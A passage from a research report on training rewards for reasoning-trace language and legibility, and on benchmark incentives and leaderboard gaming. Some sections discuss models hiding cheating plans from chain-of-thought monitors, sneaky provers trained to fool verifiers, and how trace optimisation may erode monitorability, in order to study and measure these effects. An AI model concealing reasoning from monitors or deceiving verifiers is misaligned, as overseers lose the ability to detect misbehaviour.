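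- accuracy alone: c
- weighted sum: 0.9c + 0.1t
- pass or fail: c if t = 1, and −1 if t = 0

Under the pass-or-fail reward, a wrong answer reasoned in Thai earns 0 and a right answer reasoned in English earns −1. The reward therefore ranks single responses lexicographically, by language first and correctness second. A badly formatted response also earns −1.

The full M-Thinker method adds an alignment reward, explained below, and can run for a second round. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten languages. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for the 7B model with the pass-or-fail reward alone.

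| Training | 1.5B on-language | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B joint | 7B on-language | 7B accuracy | 7B joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.0 | 37.3 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 58.6 | 18.0 |
| Accuracy alone | 15.5 | 50.0 | 8.1 | 18.2 | 65.4 | 12.3 |
| Weighted sum | 18.6 | 48.0 | 9.7 | 75.1 | 58.6 | 45.0 |
| Pass or fail | 95.8 | 35.8 | 34.4 | – | – | – |
| Full method, one round | 91.8 | 39.9 | 36.9 | 96.9 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
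| Full method, two rounds | 89.5 | 44.6 | 40.7 | 96.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Training on accuracy alone gave both models their largest single-round accuracy gain. But in the eight languages other than English and Chinese, neither model produced any response that passed the test for using the user's language. The small model's 15.5% average pass rate comes entirely from English and Chinese questions.

The weighted sum barely helped the small model, which also scored zero in all eight of those languages. The pass-or-fail reward raised its on-language rate to 95.8% and tripled its joint accuracy, but left its accuracy 14.3 points below that of the version trained on accuracy alone and slightly below its starting level. In Korean, the drop was from 50.2% to 23.8%.

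Each of these results comes from one training run, and Zhang and colleagues picked the best of the checkpoints saved late in training. This could explain differences of a few points in accuracy, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between an on-language rate of 0% under one reward and 98% or more under another.

### The weighted sum's break-even point

The failure of the weighted sum follows from its exchange rate. Suppose a model answers a share a₁ of the problems correctly when it reasons in the user's language, and a share a₂ when it reasons in English. Its average reward is then:

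- staying in the user's language: 0.9a₁ + 0.1
- leaving it: 0.9a₂

Abandoning the language raises the score when 0.9(a₂ − a₁) is more than 0.1, which means accuracy must rise by more than 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11.1 points. This matches the weighted index's exchange rate of 9 to 1, since a model that abandons a language completely loses 100 points of on-language rate.

For any accuracy weight w, the break-even gap is (1 − w) ÷ w. At w = 0.8 it is 25 points, and at w = 0.5 it is 100 points, so switching languages could never raise the average reward. The average reward changes linearly with the on-language rate, so if the gap is the same on every problem, the best rate is either 0% or 100%. A small language bonus is therefore unlikely to produce a compromise between the two.

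The paper's tables allow a rough check of this, although Zhang and colleagues do not make the calculation themselves. The accuracy-only models never stayed in any of the eight languages below, so their accuracy serves as an estimate of a₂. For the 1.5B model, the estimate of a₁ comes from the pass-or-fail version. For the 7B model, the nearest substitute is the full method after one round. The table compares the resulting gaps between a₁ and a₂ with the on-language rate after training on the weighted sum.

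| Language | Trained on? | 1.5B gap (points) | 1.5B on-language rate (%) | 7B gap (points) | 7B on-language rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Yes | 26.4 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Japanese | Yes | 20.6 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 91.2 |
| Thai | Yes | 18.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 90.2 |
| French | Yes | 15.1 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 99.5 |
| Portuguese | Yes | 11.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 99.1 |
| Arabic | No | 17.1 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
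| Vietnamese | No | 16.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 81.8 |
| Spanish | No | 10.6 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 99.2 |

The calculation fits the small model well. Every language it trained on has a gap above 11.1 points, though Portuguese is only just above, and the model stopped using all of them. It also stopped using Spanish, where the gap is slightly below 11.1 points, but it had no Spanish training questions and probably carried over what it learned from French and Portuguese.

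For the 7B model, the calculation correctly predicts whether the model switches languages for Korean, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese. Thai is borderline. The calculation wrongly predicts that the model would switch out of Japanese and stay in Arabic.

Arabic is easier to explain because it was not a training language, so the bonus never applied to an Arabic trace. The 7B gaps are also probably too small, because the full method's alignment reward raises accuracy in the user's language. It raised Arabic accuracy by 3.3 points in the 1.5B model, and correcting the 7B Arabic gap by a similar amount would put it just above break-even.

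The same correction makes the Japanese result harder to explain. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be part of the explanation. Suppose the model solves a problem in all eight attempts, four of them in Japanese. The Japanese attempts get a reward of 1.0 and the others get 0.9. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had been right and four wrong. So on problems the model always solves, a bonus of 0.1 affects training as much as a bonus of 0.9. A strong model has more of these problems, which would favour staying in Japanese. The break-even figure doesn't account for this effect, and it compares finished models rather than tracking how they changed during training.

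Even so, the calculation suggests a simple fix that Zhang and colleagues did not test. The small model's largest gap was 26.4 points, in Korean, so an accuracy weight below about 0.79 should have made it worth staying in the question's language in every case. On the larger model, the weighted sum was already fairly close to working. Its average joint accuracy, excluding Korean and Arabic, is 56.1%, compared with 59.1% for one round of the full method.

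### The alignment reward

The full method is meant to recover the accuracy that the language condition takes away. For each training question, the model first solves the English version. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then lists the key intermediate results in that English trace and scores the share, s, that also appears in the trace in the other language. A correct answer in the right language earns 1 + s instead of 1.

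This raised the small model's accuracy from 35.8% to 39.9%, and a second round raised it to 44.6%. After two rounds, the 7B model was 1.8 points less accurate than the version trained on accuracy alone. This comparison favors the method because the accuracy-only version had only one round.

The gains did not reach every language. The small model's on-language rate in Arabic was 73.9% with the pass-or-fail reward, 33.3% after one round of the full method and 11.0% after two. Joint accuracy also depended on the grader. It was 32.9% with a small Qwen model in place of DeepSeek-V3, lower than with no alignment reward.

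### Hints for a strict reward

A strict condition has a practical weakness that a weighted sum doesn't. If a model can rarely solve a problem in Thai, all eight attempts may fail and earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing. To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues first trained the models on about 20,000 worked solutions, and kept only questions on which some of the eight attempts succeeded in the right language and others didn't.

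*Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds hints to the prompt during training. Its method, LANG, starts with a whole worked solution in the question's language, then keeps a shorter and shorter opening of it until no hint is left. The hints end at different times for high-, medium- and low-resource languages, depending on how often the model's attempts at a problem include a useful success. The reward is joint accuracy applied to one response, which is 1 if the language, format and answer are all right and 0 otherwise.

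They compared several kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again averaging over MMATH's ten languages.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Joint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.8 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy and format only | 28.9 | 3.3 |
| Language reward added | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| M-Thinker's full method | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| LANG | 29.4 | 28.6 |

The accuracy-only reward had the same effect as in M-Thinker. Joint accuracy was at most 0.7% in every language other than English. Adding a language reward lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with the 14.3 points that the small Distilled-R1 model lost. M-Thinker's alignment reward also did worse here than the simpler language reward, although the two runs used different training questions.

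Of the versions with a language condition, only LANG is as accurate as the accuracy-only version. But LANG had hints from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the accuracy-only version had none, so this result doesn't show that models can now reason in the user's language without losing accuracy. A fair comparison would give hints to both versions.

The collapse into English was also less complete on PolyMath, the benchmark with four levels of difficulty. The same accuracy-only model had an average accuracy of 14.5% and a joint accuracy of 12.3% on it, with large losses in only a few languages, such as Thai (14.7% to 1.4%) and Bengali (15.7% to 4.5%). Fan and colleagues used separate prompts for the two benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference. A developer who trains a model on accuracy and tests its language on only one benchmark could therefore miss a collapse that another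 would reveal.

Training reward is also a poor guide to test performance. When the researchers kept the hints at full strength throughout training, the reward rose, but the model did worse on the test, which had no hints, and began to repeat itself.

### Accuracy-only training that left the language alone

The Greek study is a counterexample to the collapse. Kirouane and Petrocheilos taught an Alibaba model to reason in Greek from written examples, then trained three versions of it with reinforcement learning. The first was rewarded for correctness, answer format and finishing within the length limit, but not for language. The second had the same reward plus a language term, and the third, a control, received random rewards.

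Before this round, 97.98% of the traces for Greek questions were already in Greek, so the language term could raise that share very little. Afterwards the figure was 98.22% without the language term, 98.02% with it and 98.06% with random rewards. These differences are no larger than sampling error.

The contrast with M-Thinker could partly reflect how often each model already reasoned in the language of the question. The Greek model started with 98% of its traces in Greek, so only about 15% of groups of eight attempts at a Greek question would include a trace in another language. GRPO can favour English traces only when the model writes some. M-Thinker's 7B model began reinforcement learning with an on-language rate of only 14% in its training languages. Switching to English may also have offered the Greek model a smaller gain in accuracy. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed only the language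 of the trace, accuracy differed by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points.

The training was also much shorter, at 16,000 attempts, compared with 1.8 million under M-Thinker's schedule of 15 passes through 15,000 questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos limit their claim to their own set-up, and the model might still have gradually stopped using Greek in a longer run.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

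In all these methods, the model uses the trace to find the answer and the reader uses the same trace to check it. Another line of work uses separate texts for these two purposes. It began with an OpenAI study on the problem of illegible English.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded only correct answers. The model began to write longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, and these eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers stayed right. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

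The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct. The prover then trains in two roles. The helpful role is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier trains on the new sneaky solutions, which makes it harder to fool. The idea is that if a weak but well-trained model can check a solution, a person will also find it easier to check.

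Kirchner and colleagues compared rules for combining correctness with convincingness. The obvious rule, a correctness gate, gave helpful solutions the verifier's score if they were right and a fixed penalty if they were wrong. The rule that worked best put convincingness first. It penalized any solution whose verifier score was below the average for its problem, even if the solution was right. Correctness only determined whether the other solutions gained or lost reward.

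After several rounds, the prover had become much more accurate, and people could judge its helpful solutions as well as they could judge the original model's. It was still less accurate than the version trained on correctness alone, a difference the researchers called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the prover and 80% for the version trained on correctness alone.

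Kim and Lee try to remove the tax by using two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and has to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and argues for a wrong one, which again trains the verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
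|---|---|
| Original model (Llama-2-7b-chat) | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

Accuracy no longer drops, but the design almost guarantees this, since a translator that copies the solver's answer can hardly be less accurate than the solver. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so it is unknown whether people find the translations easier to check. They suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no space to reason before writing the proof. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

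The more basic limitation is that Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver, even if it gets there by a completely different route. When the solver is wrong, the translator's task is to make a convincing case for the wrong answer, and their proof describes both translators as trying to trick the verifier in such cases. The reader is protected only if the verifier can detect the wrong answer.

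This may be an acceptable trade-off for a Thai speaker checking a maths problem. The solver could work in English and the translator could write a proof in Thai, whose validity wouldn't depend on how the solver found it. But the translation is nearly useless to someone who wants to know whether the model followed a hint or cheated on a coding test, because it need not mention anything the solver did.

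### The objection to training on traces

The same worry applies to rewards on the trace itself. A model can earn a reward for a readable trace by reasoning more readably or by writing readable text that has less to do with how it reaches the answer. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, so training may produce either.

Guan and colleagues stated in April 2026 that OpenAI's policy is to aim to avoid "applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". The company has a practical reason for caution, because it already monitors traces to catch misbehaviour in its models, including agents it uses internally, and this monitoring only works while the traces are informative.

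The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives similar advice in its *Issue Brief* (2026). All else equal, it says, developers should prefer not to train traces to "look nice", and should avoid training them for any purpose except better outputs and actions. But it accepts that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. The brief cites earlier research on models learning to obscure their reasoning but has no experiment of its own.

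Neither document discusses the language of the trace. Read literally, the Forum's advice counts against M-Thinker's language condition, because keeping a trace in Thai helps the reader and tends to lower accuracy. OpenAI's wording might allow the condition, because it doesn't define strong pressure.

The Greek study shows how the problem could arise with language. Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their reward against 28 kinds of bad response. A draft version gave full marks to a trace of fluent Greek that contained no computation, so they required the trace to include at least one intermediate value other than the answer. The researchers wrote this exploit themselves and no model had found it, but the draft reward would have reinforced it in any model that produced it during training.

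### The case for rewarding trace language

Supporters of language rewards can reply that traces change even when they are left out of the reward. Training on accuracy alone removed eight languages from M-Thinker's traces and made the GPT-4-family model's solutions unintelligible. Never training on traces protects what they contain, but it can leave users with nothing readable. According to Kirouane and Petrocheilos, DeepSeek added a language reward when developing R1 because unrestricted training had led to traces in mixed languages, and it accepted a small loss of performance.

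A language reward also puts pressure on a much narrower feature than most rewards on traces would, because a detector checks only which language the words are in, not their meaning. A model that plans to cheat on a test can write the plan in Thai and get the same reward, so it gains nothing by hiding the plan. But if the reward comes from a monitor that penalises signs of cheating, leaving the plan out of the trace directly raises the score. M-Thinker's alignment reward is somewhere between these two. It rewards stating intermediate results that match the English trace, whether or not the model used them.

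The small M-Thinker model's accuracy fell by 18 points when it switched to Thai. If the model had been reasoning internally and its Thai trace had not affected its answers, accuracy should have held up. The simplest explanation is that the model still relied on the trace and was worse at reasoning in Thai.

This argument gets weaker as training methods improve. LANG loses almost no accuracy, which could mean that the model has learned to reason well in each language or that its answers depend less on what it writes. Fan and colleagues decoded the activity of the model's intermediate layers into words and found the question's language throughout, rather than English with a translation at the end. This is mildly encouraging evidence about the language of the computation, but it doesn't show whether the written steps led to the answer.

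### An experiment that could decide between them

None of the language-training experiments measured monitorability, so the dispute about language rewards is mostly about an untested prediction. Researchers can now check it with the tests that OpenAI released in April 2026. They could train two copies of one model on the same questions for the same number of steps, with a language term in only one copy's reward. A third copy, trained with random rewards as in the Greek study, would show the effect of the training steps alone. The researchers would then run OpenAI's hint test on Thai questions and compare the copies' g-mean².

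Guan and colleagues distinguish two reasons a monitor can fail on a trace. The relevant information may be missing, or it may be there in a form the monitor can't read. Testing with one monitor that reads Thai fluently and another that reads it badly would separate these. If the copy trained on language scores lower than the other copy even with the fluent monitor, information has probably gone missing and the objection is right. If it scores lower only with the weaker monitor, the information is still there, and a better monitor or a translation would recover it. If the two copies score about the same with the fluent monitor, this reward has done no detectable harm.

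Longer traces are generally easier to monitor, so the researcher would have to compare traces of similar length. The comparison should include only questions on which the hint works for both copies. Each copy would need more than one run because results can vary considerably with the random seed, and a short run might miss damage that appears only after long training.

The researcher could test this more directly by replacing a key Thai step in the trace with a wrong one, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the copy trained on language changes its answers less often than the other copy, its answers depend less on its traces. A model that notices the error and corrects it would also keep its answer, so the researcher would have to count those cases separately.

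Until someone runs such tests, a developer can use the trace score to judge a training run without including the score in the reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this by deciding in advance that no result would count as a success if fewer than 97% of traces were in Greek. The version with no language term in its reward met this threshold. Choosing among many runs this way still favours traces that look right, but far less strongly than rewarding every attempt does. The method also requires a run that passes, and M-Thinker's accuracy-only versions would have failed any such threshold.

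## How developers and rankings respond to a published rule

Each developer chooses its own training rewards, but a published ranking gives all of them a reason to favour whatever raises their place. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described what is now a standard economic model of this situation, in which an employer pays a worker for several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has less reason to spend time on creative thinking. When tasks compete for the same hours, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the rest, so the best reward for a well-measured task can be weaker than it would be if it were the worker's only task.

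### Benchmark weights as incentives

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to benchmarks. A designer publishes a weight for each test item. A lab decides how much to spend on activities such as pretraining, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, each of which may raise scores on several items at once. The lab wants a high score, but the work costs money, and the lab dislikes the risk that a training run will turn out badly. The designer anticipates this and picks the weights that do society the most good after subtracting the lab's costs and the burden of the risk.

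With a single item, the best weight is:

v = w × x ÷ (x + r × s)

Here w is the value to society of one point of improvement (not the accuracy weight of the earlier indices), x is how much improvement a given weight buys, s is the variance of the noise in the score, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. Without noise, the weight equals the item's value. If r × s is as large as x, the weight halves. Noise doesn't change how hard the lab works in this model, but it exposes the lab to luck, and the designer counts that as a cost. For many items the formula has the same form in matrices:

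v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

M records how cheaply the items improve and which of them improve together, and Σ records the noise.

Other things being equal, an item that is easier to improve gets a higher weight, because the same reward produces more improvement. If an item is easy to improve without benefit, its weight is low only because its w is low. This is awkward for trace scores because w applies to the score, so every point counts equally however the lab obtained it. A legibility grade can rise because the model reasons more clearly or because someone taught it to write tidier sentences. To separate the two, the designer has to value the lab's activities instead of its scores.

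### A trace score that editing can raise

Suppose a lab can do three things. Solving work raises accuracy, clarifying work raises the trace score and helps readers, and surface editing raises the trace score without helping anyone. One unit of any of them adds a point to the relevant score. A unit of solving or clarifying is worth 1 to users, and a unit of editing is worth nothing. The costs are:

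solving² ÷ 2 + clarifying² ÷ 2 + editing² ÷ 8

The lab continues with each activity until another unit would cost more than it earns. If the accuracy weight is v_A and the trace weight is v_T, the lab does v_A units of solving, v_T of clarifying and 4v_T of editing. Four fifths of any gain in the trace score therefore comes from editing and is worthless to users. In the table, the accuracy weight stays at 1, and net benefit is the value to users minus the lab's costs.

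| Trace weight | Clarifying | Editing | Rise in trace score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1.0 |

The best trace weight is 0.2, and any weight above 0.4 is worse than ignoring the traces. The leaderboard looks most impressive with equal weights, but they produce the worst outcome. Noise lowers the best weight further, to 0.1 if r × s for the trace score is 5.

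A better test would help much more than a better weight. If editing did not affect the trace score, the best trace weight and the net benefit would both be 1.

Suppose solving and editing now compete because the same staff do both, which adds solving × editing ÷ 4 to the cost. At equal weights, the lab then does four units of editing and no solving, which is an extreme form of Holmström and Milgrom's effect.

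The numbers are invented, and how well they apply depends on which trace score is used. The on-language rate is certainly easy to raise, since a hundred training examples were enough to switch Distilled-R1-7B to Telugu, but a Telugu speaker gains something from a trace in Telugu. Legibility grades seem more likely to be raised by editing alone.

Haupt and colleagues measured the inputs to their formula on a suite of standard tests but did not calculate the best weights. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, and pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%. Items in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. An average that weights all items equally would therefore encourage labs to focus on items that fine-tuning can improve. The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters, so the ratio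 could be quite different for large models.

### What the theory of competition predicts

The main version of that model has only one lab, whereas a ranking makes each developer's reward depend on how the others score. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a benchmark as a game. Every AI model has an underlying quality that the developers know and the benchmark's designer doesn't. A developer can raise its model's score by training specifically for the benchmark, at a cost, and gets a reward that depends on its rank.

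They prove that current benchmarks generally create games with no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own effort. For example, if there are two developers and neither trains for the benchmark, the weaker one can train just enough to overtake the other. Both then keep increasing their effort until the weaker one finds it too expensive and stops. The stronger one can then save money by stopping too, which gives the weaker one a reason to start again. When an equilibrium does exist, it ranks the models correctly.

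As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that the designer train every model on the same small amount of benchmark data before testing it. Further training then brings smaller returns, so a developer needs a lot of it to overtake a rival. Under what they call mild conditions, they prove that this tune-before-test protocol has exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer does extra training for the benchmark and the ranking is correct. For five Qwen2.5 models, they estimated that after 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the order. But those models range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and neighbours at the top of a real leaderboard are probably much closer in quality.

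The protocol suits accuracy better than trace language. Shared training is meant to remove small benchmark-specific advantages and reveal a model's general ability. But the on-language rate measures a model's default behavior, which a few thousand training steps on Thai traces would overwrite. The evaluator would then be scoring a model that no user can get. Tuning also requires access to the weights, so it excludes most commercial models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs no separate training data and also makes rankings more consistent between related benchmarks, but this variant still changes the model.

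A common ranking could also make models more alike. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analyse a game in which developers divide their investment among several capabilities to win more comparisons. They prove that if returns diminish strongly enough and all developers turn investment into capability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which every developer builds the same mix of capabilities. Developers with different strengths may specialise. In one example with two equally weighted capabilities, each developer is four times as productive at one as at the other and invests only in that one.

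Developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, the ranking gives 65% of its weight to one capability, and two developers with very different methods produce almost identical profiles because each can improve that capability easily in its own way. Raman and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Donahue and Raghavan that the ordinary win rate can push developers towards similar models, while some weighted versions encourage specialisation. If this carries over to reasoning traces, a separate ranking for each language would let a developer that is unusually good at Telugu specialise in it, while a single index over all languages might not.

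### Observed convergence and a simulated market

Raman and colleagues then looked at ratings from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 more points there. A rating that was low by chance would inflate both the gap and the later gain, but correcting for this barely changed the figure.

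The models still had distinct strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Raman and colleagues observed these patterns while the leaderboard existed, but don't claim that it caused them. Developers would presumably have worked on their weak spots anyway. None of the eight categories scores reasoning traces, so the data can't show how a trace score would change developers' behaviour.

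A simulation can vary the rule while holding everything else fixed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, 51 groups of consumers, funders, a regulator, news media and 13 benchmarks. Over 40 simulated months, developers learn which investments raise their scores, while consumers' satisfaction depends on what the models can do. Hiding a benchmark's questions and its weighting of capabilities narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which capabilities the hidden version rewarded.

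Dave and colleagues chose the consumers' needs and the form of the scores, so the gap they measured is partly built in. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. The relevant hypothesis here is that keeping a test secret doesn't fix a bad weighting, since a test that gives too much credit for tidy prose would still do so if it were hidden.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue for keeping the questions secret and publishing the procedures. This seems right for a combined score, because developers can't memorise questions they haven't seen, and users can still find out how many readable traces count as much as one correct answer in the ranking.

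### Mean win rate and the Borda count

Some rankings avoid exchange rates between scores by using only the order of the models on each task. Mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. The Borda count gives the worst of n models on a task 0 points, the next worst 1, and so on up to n − 1 for the best, then adds up each model's points across tasks. Without ties, both methods produce the same ranking. An evaluator can use either one to combine percentages, seconds and legibility grades without rescaling them.

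The drawback is that the margin between two models depends on how many others lie between them. Among the twelve AIME configurations, with accuracy and on-language rate as the two tasks, Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix comes first with 18 of a possible 22 points. Distilled-R1-32B with the prefix has 15, and Skywork-OR1-32B under the plain instruction has 12.

Adding four weaker models, each with an accuracy between 17.0% and 44.8% and an on-language rate below 32.9%, reverses the ranking. Skywork-OR1-32B under the plain instruction beats all four on both accuracy and language and gains 8 points. Distilled-R1-32B beats them only on language and gains 4. The Skywork configuration now leads 20 to 19, although neither model has changed. Such entries are easy to find, since Skywork-OR1-7B under the plain instruction already meets these conditions.

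Adding a model can also reverse the order of existing models on real leaderboards. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on MMLU, a set of 57 exam subjects, by accuracy, running time and length of output. In world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already listed, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) added systems to a ranking on the older GLUE benchmark one at a time until there were 30. The additions changed the existing order about 8 times on average under the Borda count and never under the arithmetic mean.

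Pairwise majority avoids the problem by ranking one model above another if it wins on more of the metrics. But it can produce cycles, with A above B, B above C and C above A. *Beyond Arrow* reports such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, using sets of three metrics. With only accuracy and a trace score there are no cycles, but the majority rule adds little because it gives the same result as Pareto dominance.

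### How many tasks a developer must train on

Rank-based rules do have one clear advantage, which is that they are harder to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. The table gives the median over all the models listed.

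| Benchmark | Mean win rate | Arithmetic mean | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 22 | 13 | 12 |
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 44.5 | 16 | 23 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a developer can focus on the tasks with the most room for improvement, since a jump from 20% to 100% on one task makes up for small deficits on many others. Under mean win rate, a jump that large raises the score no more than a narrow win over the same rivals.

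The typical model on these lists is far from first place, though, so its developer has little reason to try. Models that could reach the top by training on a few tasks are more worrying. On BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks or fewer would be enough for 0.98% of the models (roughly 44) under the arithmetic mean and 0.49% (roughly 22) under mean win rate, although the confidence intervals for the two shares overlap. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that requires the least training is computationally hard in the worst case. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software solved the problem exactly for benchmarks of this size.

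The advantage almost disappears when there are only two tasks. Suppose a developer can raise one AIME configuration's on-language rate to 100% without changing its accuracy. Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix already leads, but four other configurations could take first place this way under either the Borda count or an equal-weight average. One of them is Distilled-R1-32B under the plain instruction, which has an accuracy of only 25.5%.

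Splitting each score by language would create more tasks. An accuracy and an on-language rate for each of eleven languages would make 22, and a developer would have to do well on most of them. But 22 may overstate the number of separate tasks, because the calculation assumes that improving one doesn't affect the others, and on-language rates move together. The prefix raises them in many languages, and the larger M-Thinker model kept to Spanish without any Spanish training questions. The eleven on-language rates might behave more like two or three tasks.

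Stanford's HELM benchmark originally used mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. In 2025 its Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, because win rates depended on which other models were listed and changed a lot with small differences in scores. Gordienko and colleagues think the choice between the two should also take resistance to manipulation into account. For a ranking with two scores that are both percentages, HELM's reasons for using mean scores seem stronger.

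### Copies and private testing

A developer can also gain places without improving any model. On Arena, the top model beats the twentieth only 58% of the time, so luck in the voting can move a model several places. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that a developer with a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning can raise that chance by submitting identical copies of a model, since each copy gets its own set of votes. Simulations based on Arena data gave the same result. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model typically lifted the model they were meant to help by 1 to 7 places, and in the most extreme case from 19th to 4th.

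Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models when they submit them. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them, so a copy that scores high by luck no longer helps. They prove that, under this rule, the possible gain from submitting copies shrinks as the number of votes grows.

Private testing lets developers benefit from the same luck, but the public never sees the versions that scored lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) analysed about two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies, notably Meta, Google and OpenAI, could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It also found that uneven access to data and decisions about which models to include or remove distorted the rankings.

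A fixed benchmark is just as vulnerable. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a 30% chance of solving any of 60 problems. The highest of their ten scores will average about 39%. In a combined ranking, the chosen version's luck would mostly be in its accuracy score, since accuracy varied far more between training runs in the Greek study than the language of the traces did. Evaluators can remove this advantage by testing the chosen version again on new problems. Requiring developers to state how many versions they tried would help readers judge the first result, but only if developers report the number honestly.

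Gaps between models on Arena have narrowed since 2025, so a point gained by luck now moves a model up more places. Researchers have also found more signs that models are tuned to particular tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared scores on 89 coding tasks with scores on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The new versions could be harder, which would explain some of the drop. The two models stayed in the same order, so the original scores were more reliable for ranking them than for measuring their ability. In an index that adds accuracy to a trace score, the size of the accuracy score matters as well as the order, because an inflated score can offset unreadable traces.

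### Models with hidden traces

Many commercial models can't be given a trace score because they don't show their reasoning traces. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their transfer study because the companies' interfaces returned only summaries of the reasoning. A summary is written after the reasoning and can differ from it. It can be in perfect Thai when the model reasoned in English, or leave out a mistake that affected the answer.

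An evaluator still has to rank these models. Suppose a closed model has 85% accuracy and a hidden trace, while its best open rival has 70% accuracy and a trace score of 90%. The average trace score on the leaderboard is 80%. With equal weights, the open model's index is 80. The closed model's index depends on what trace score the evaluator assigns it.

| Treatment of the closed model | Its index | What the treatment rewards |
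|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | None | Staying away if the traces are bad |
| Score its summary (here 98%) | 91.5 | A good summariser |
| Count the missing score as zero | 42.5 | Showing any trace at all |
| Fill in the average | 82.5 | Hiding traces that are worse than average |
| Show the possible range | 42.5 to 92.5 | Nothing directly |

Leaving closed models out keeps the comparison consistent, but the top entry is then only the best of the models that took part, and many readers will take it for the best overall. Exclusion also does little harm to a closed model's developer if accuracy rankings elsewhere still list the model.

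Scoring the summary is probably the worst option, although it is the most tempting. In the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues, people rated summaries of DeepSeek-R1's traces well above the traces. If a leaderboard treated the two alike, an open developer could raise its score by hiding its traces and publishing summaries instead. A summary score is still useful to someone who will only read summaries, but the leaderboard should report it in a separate column.

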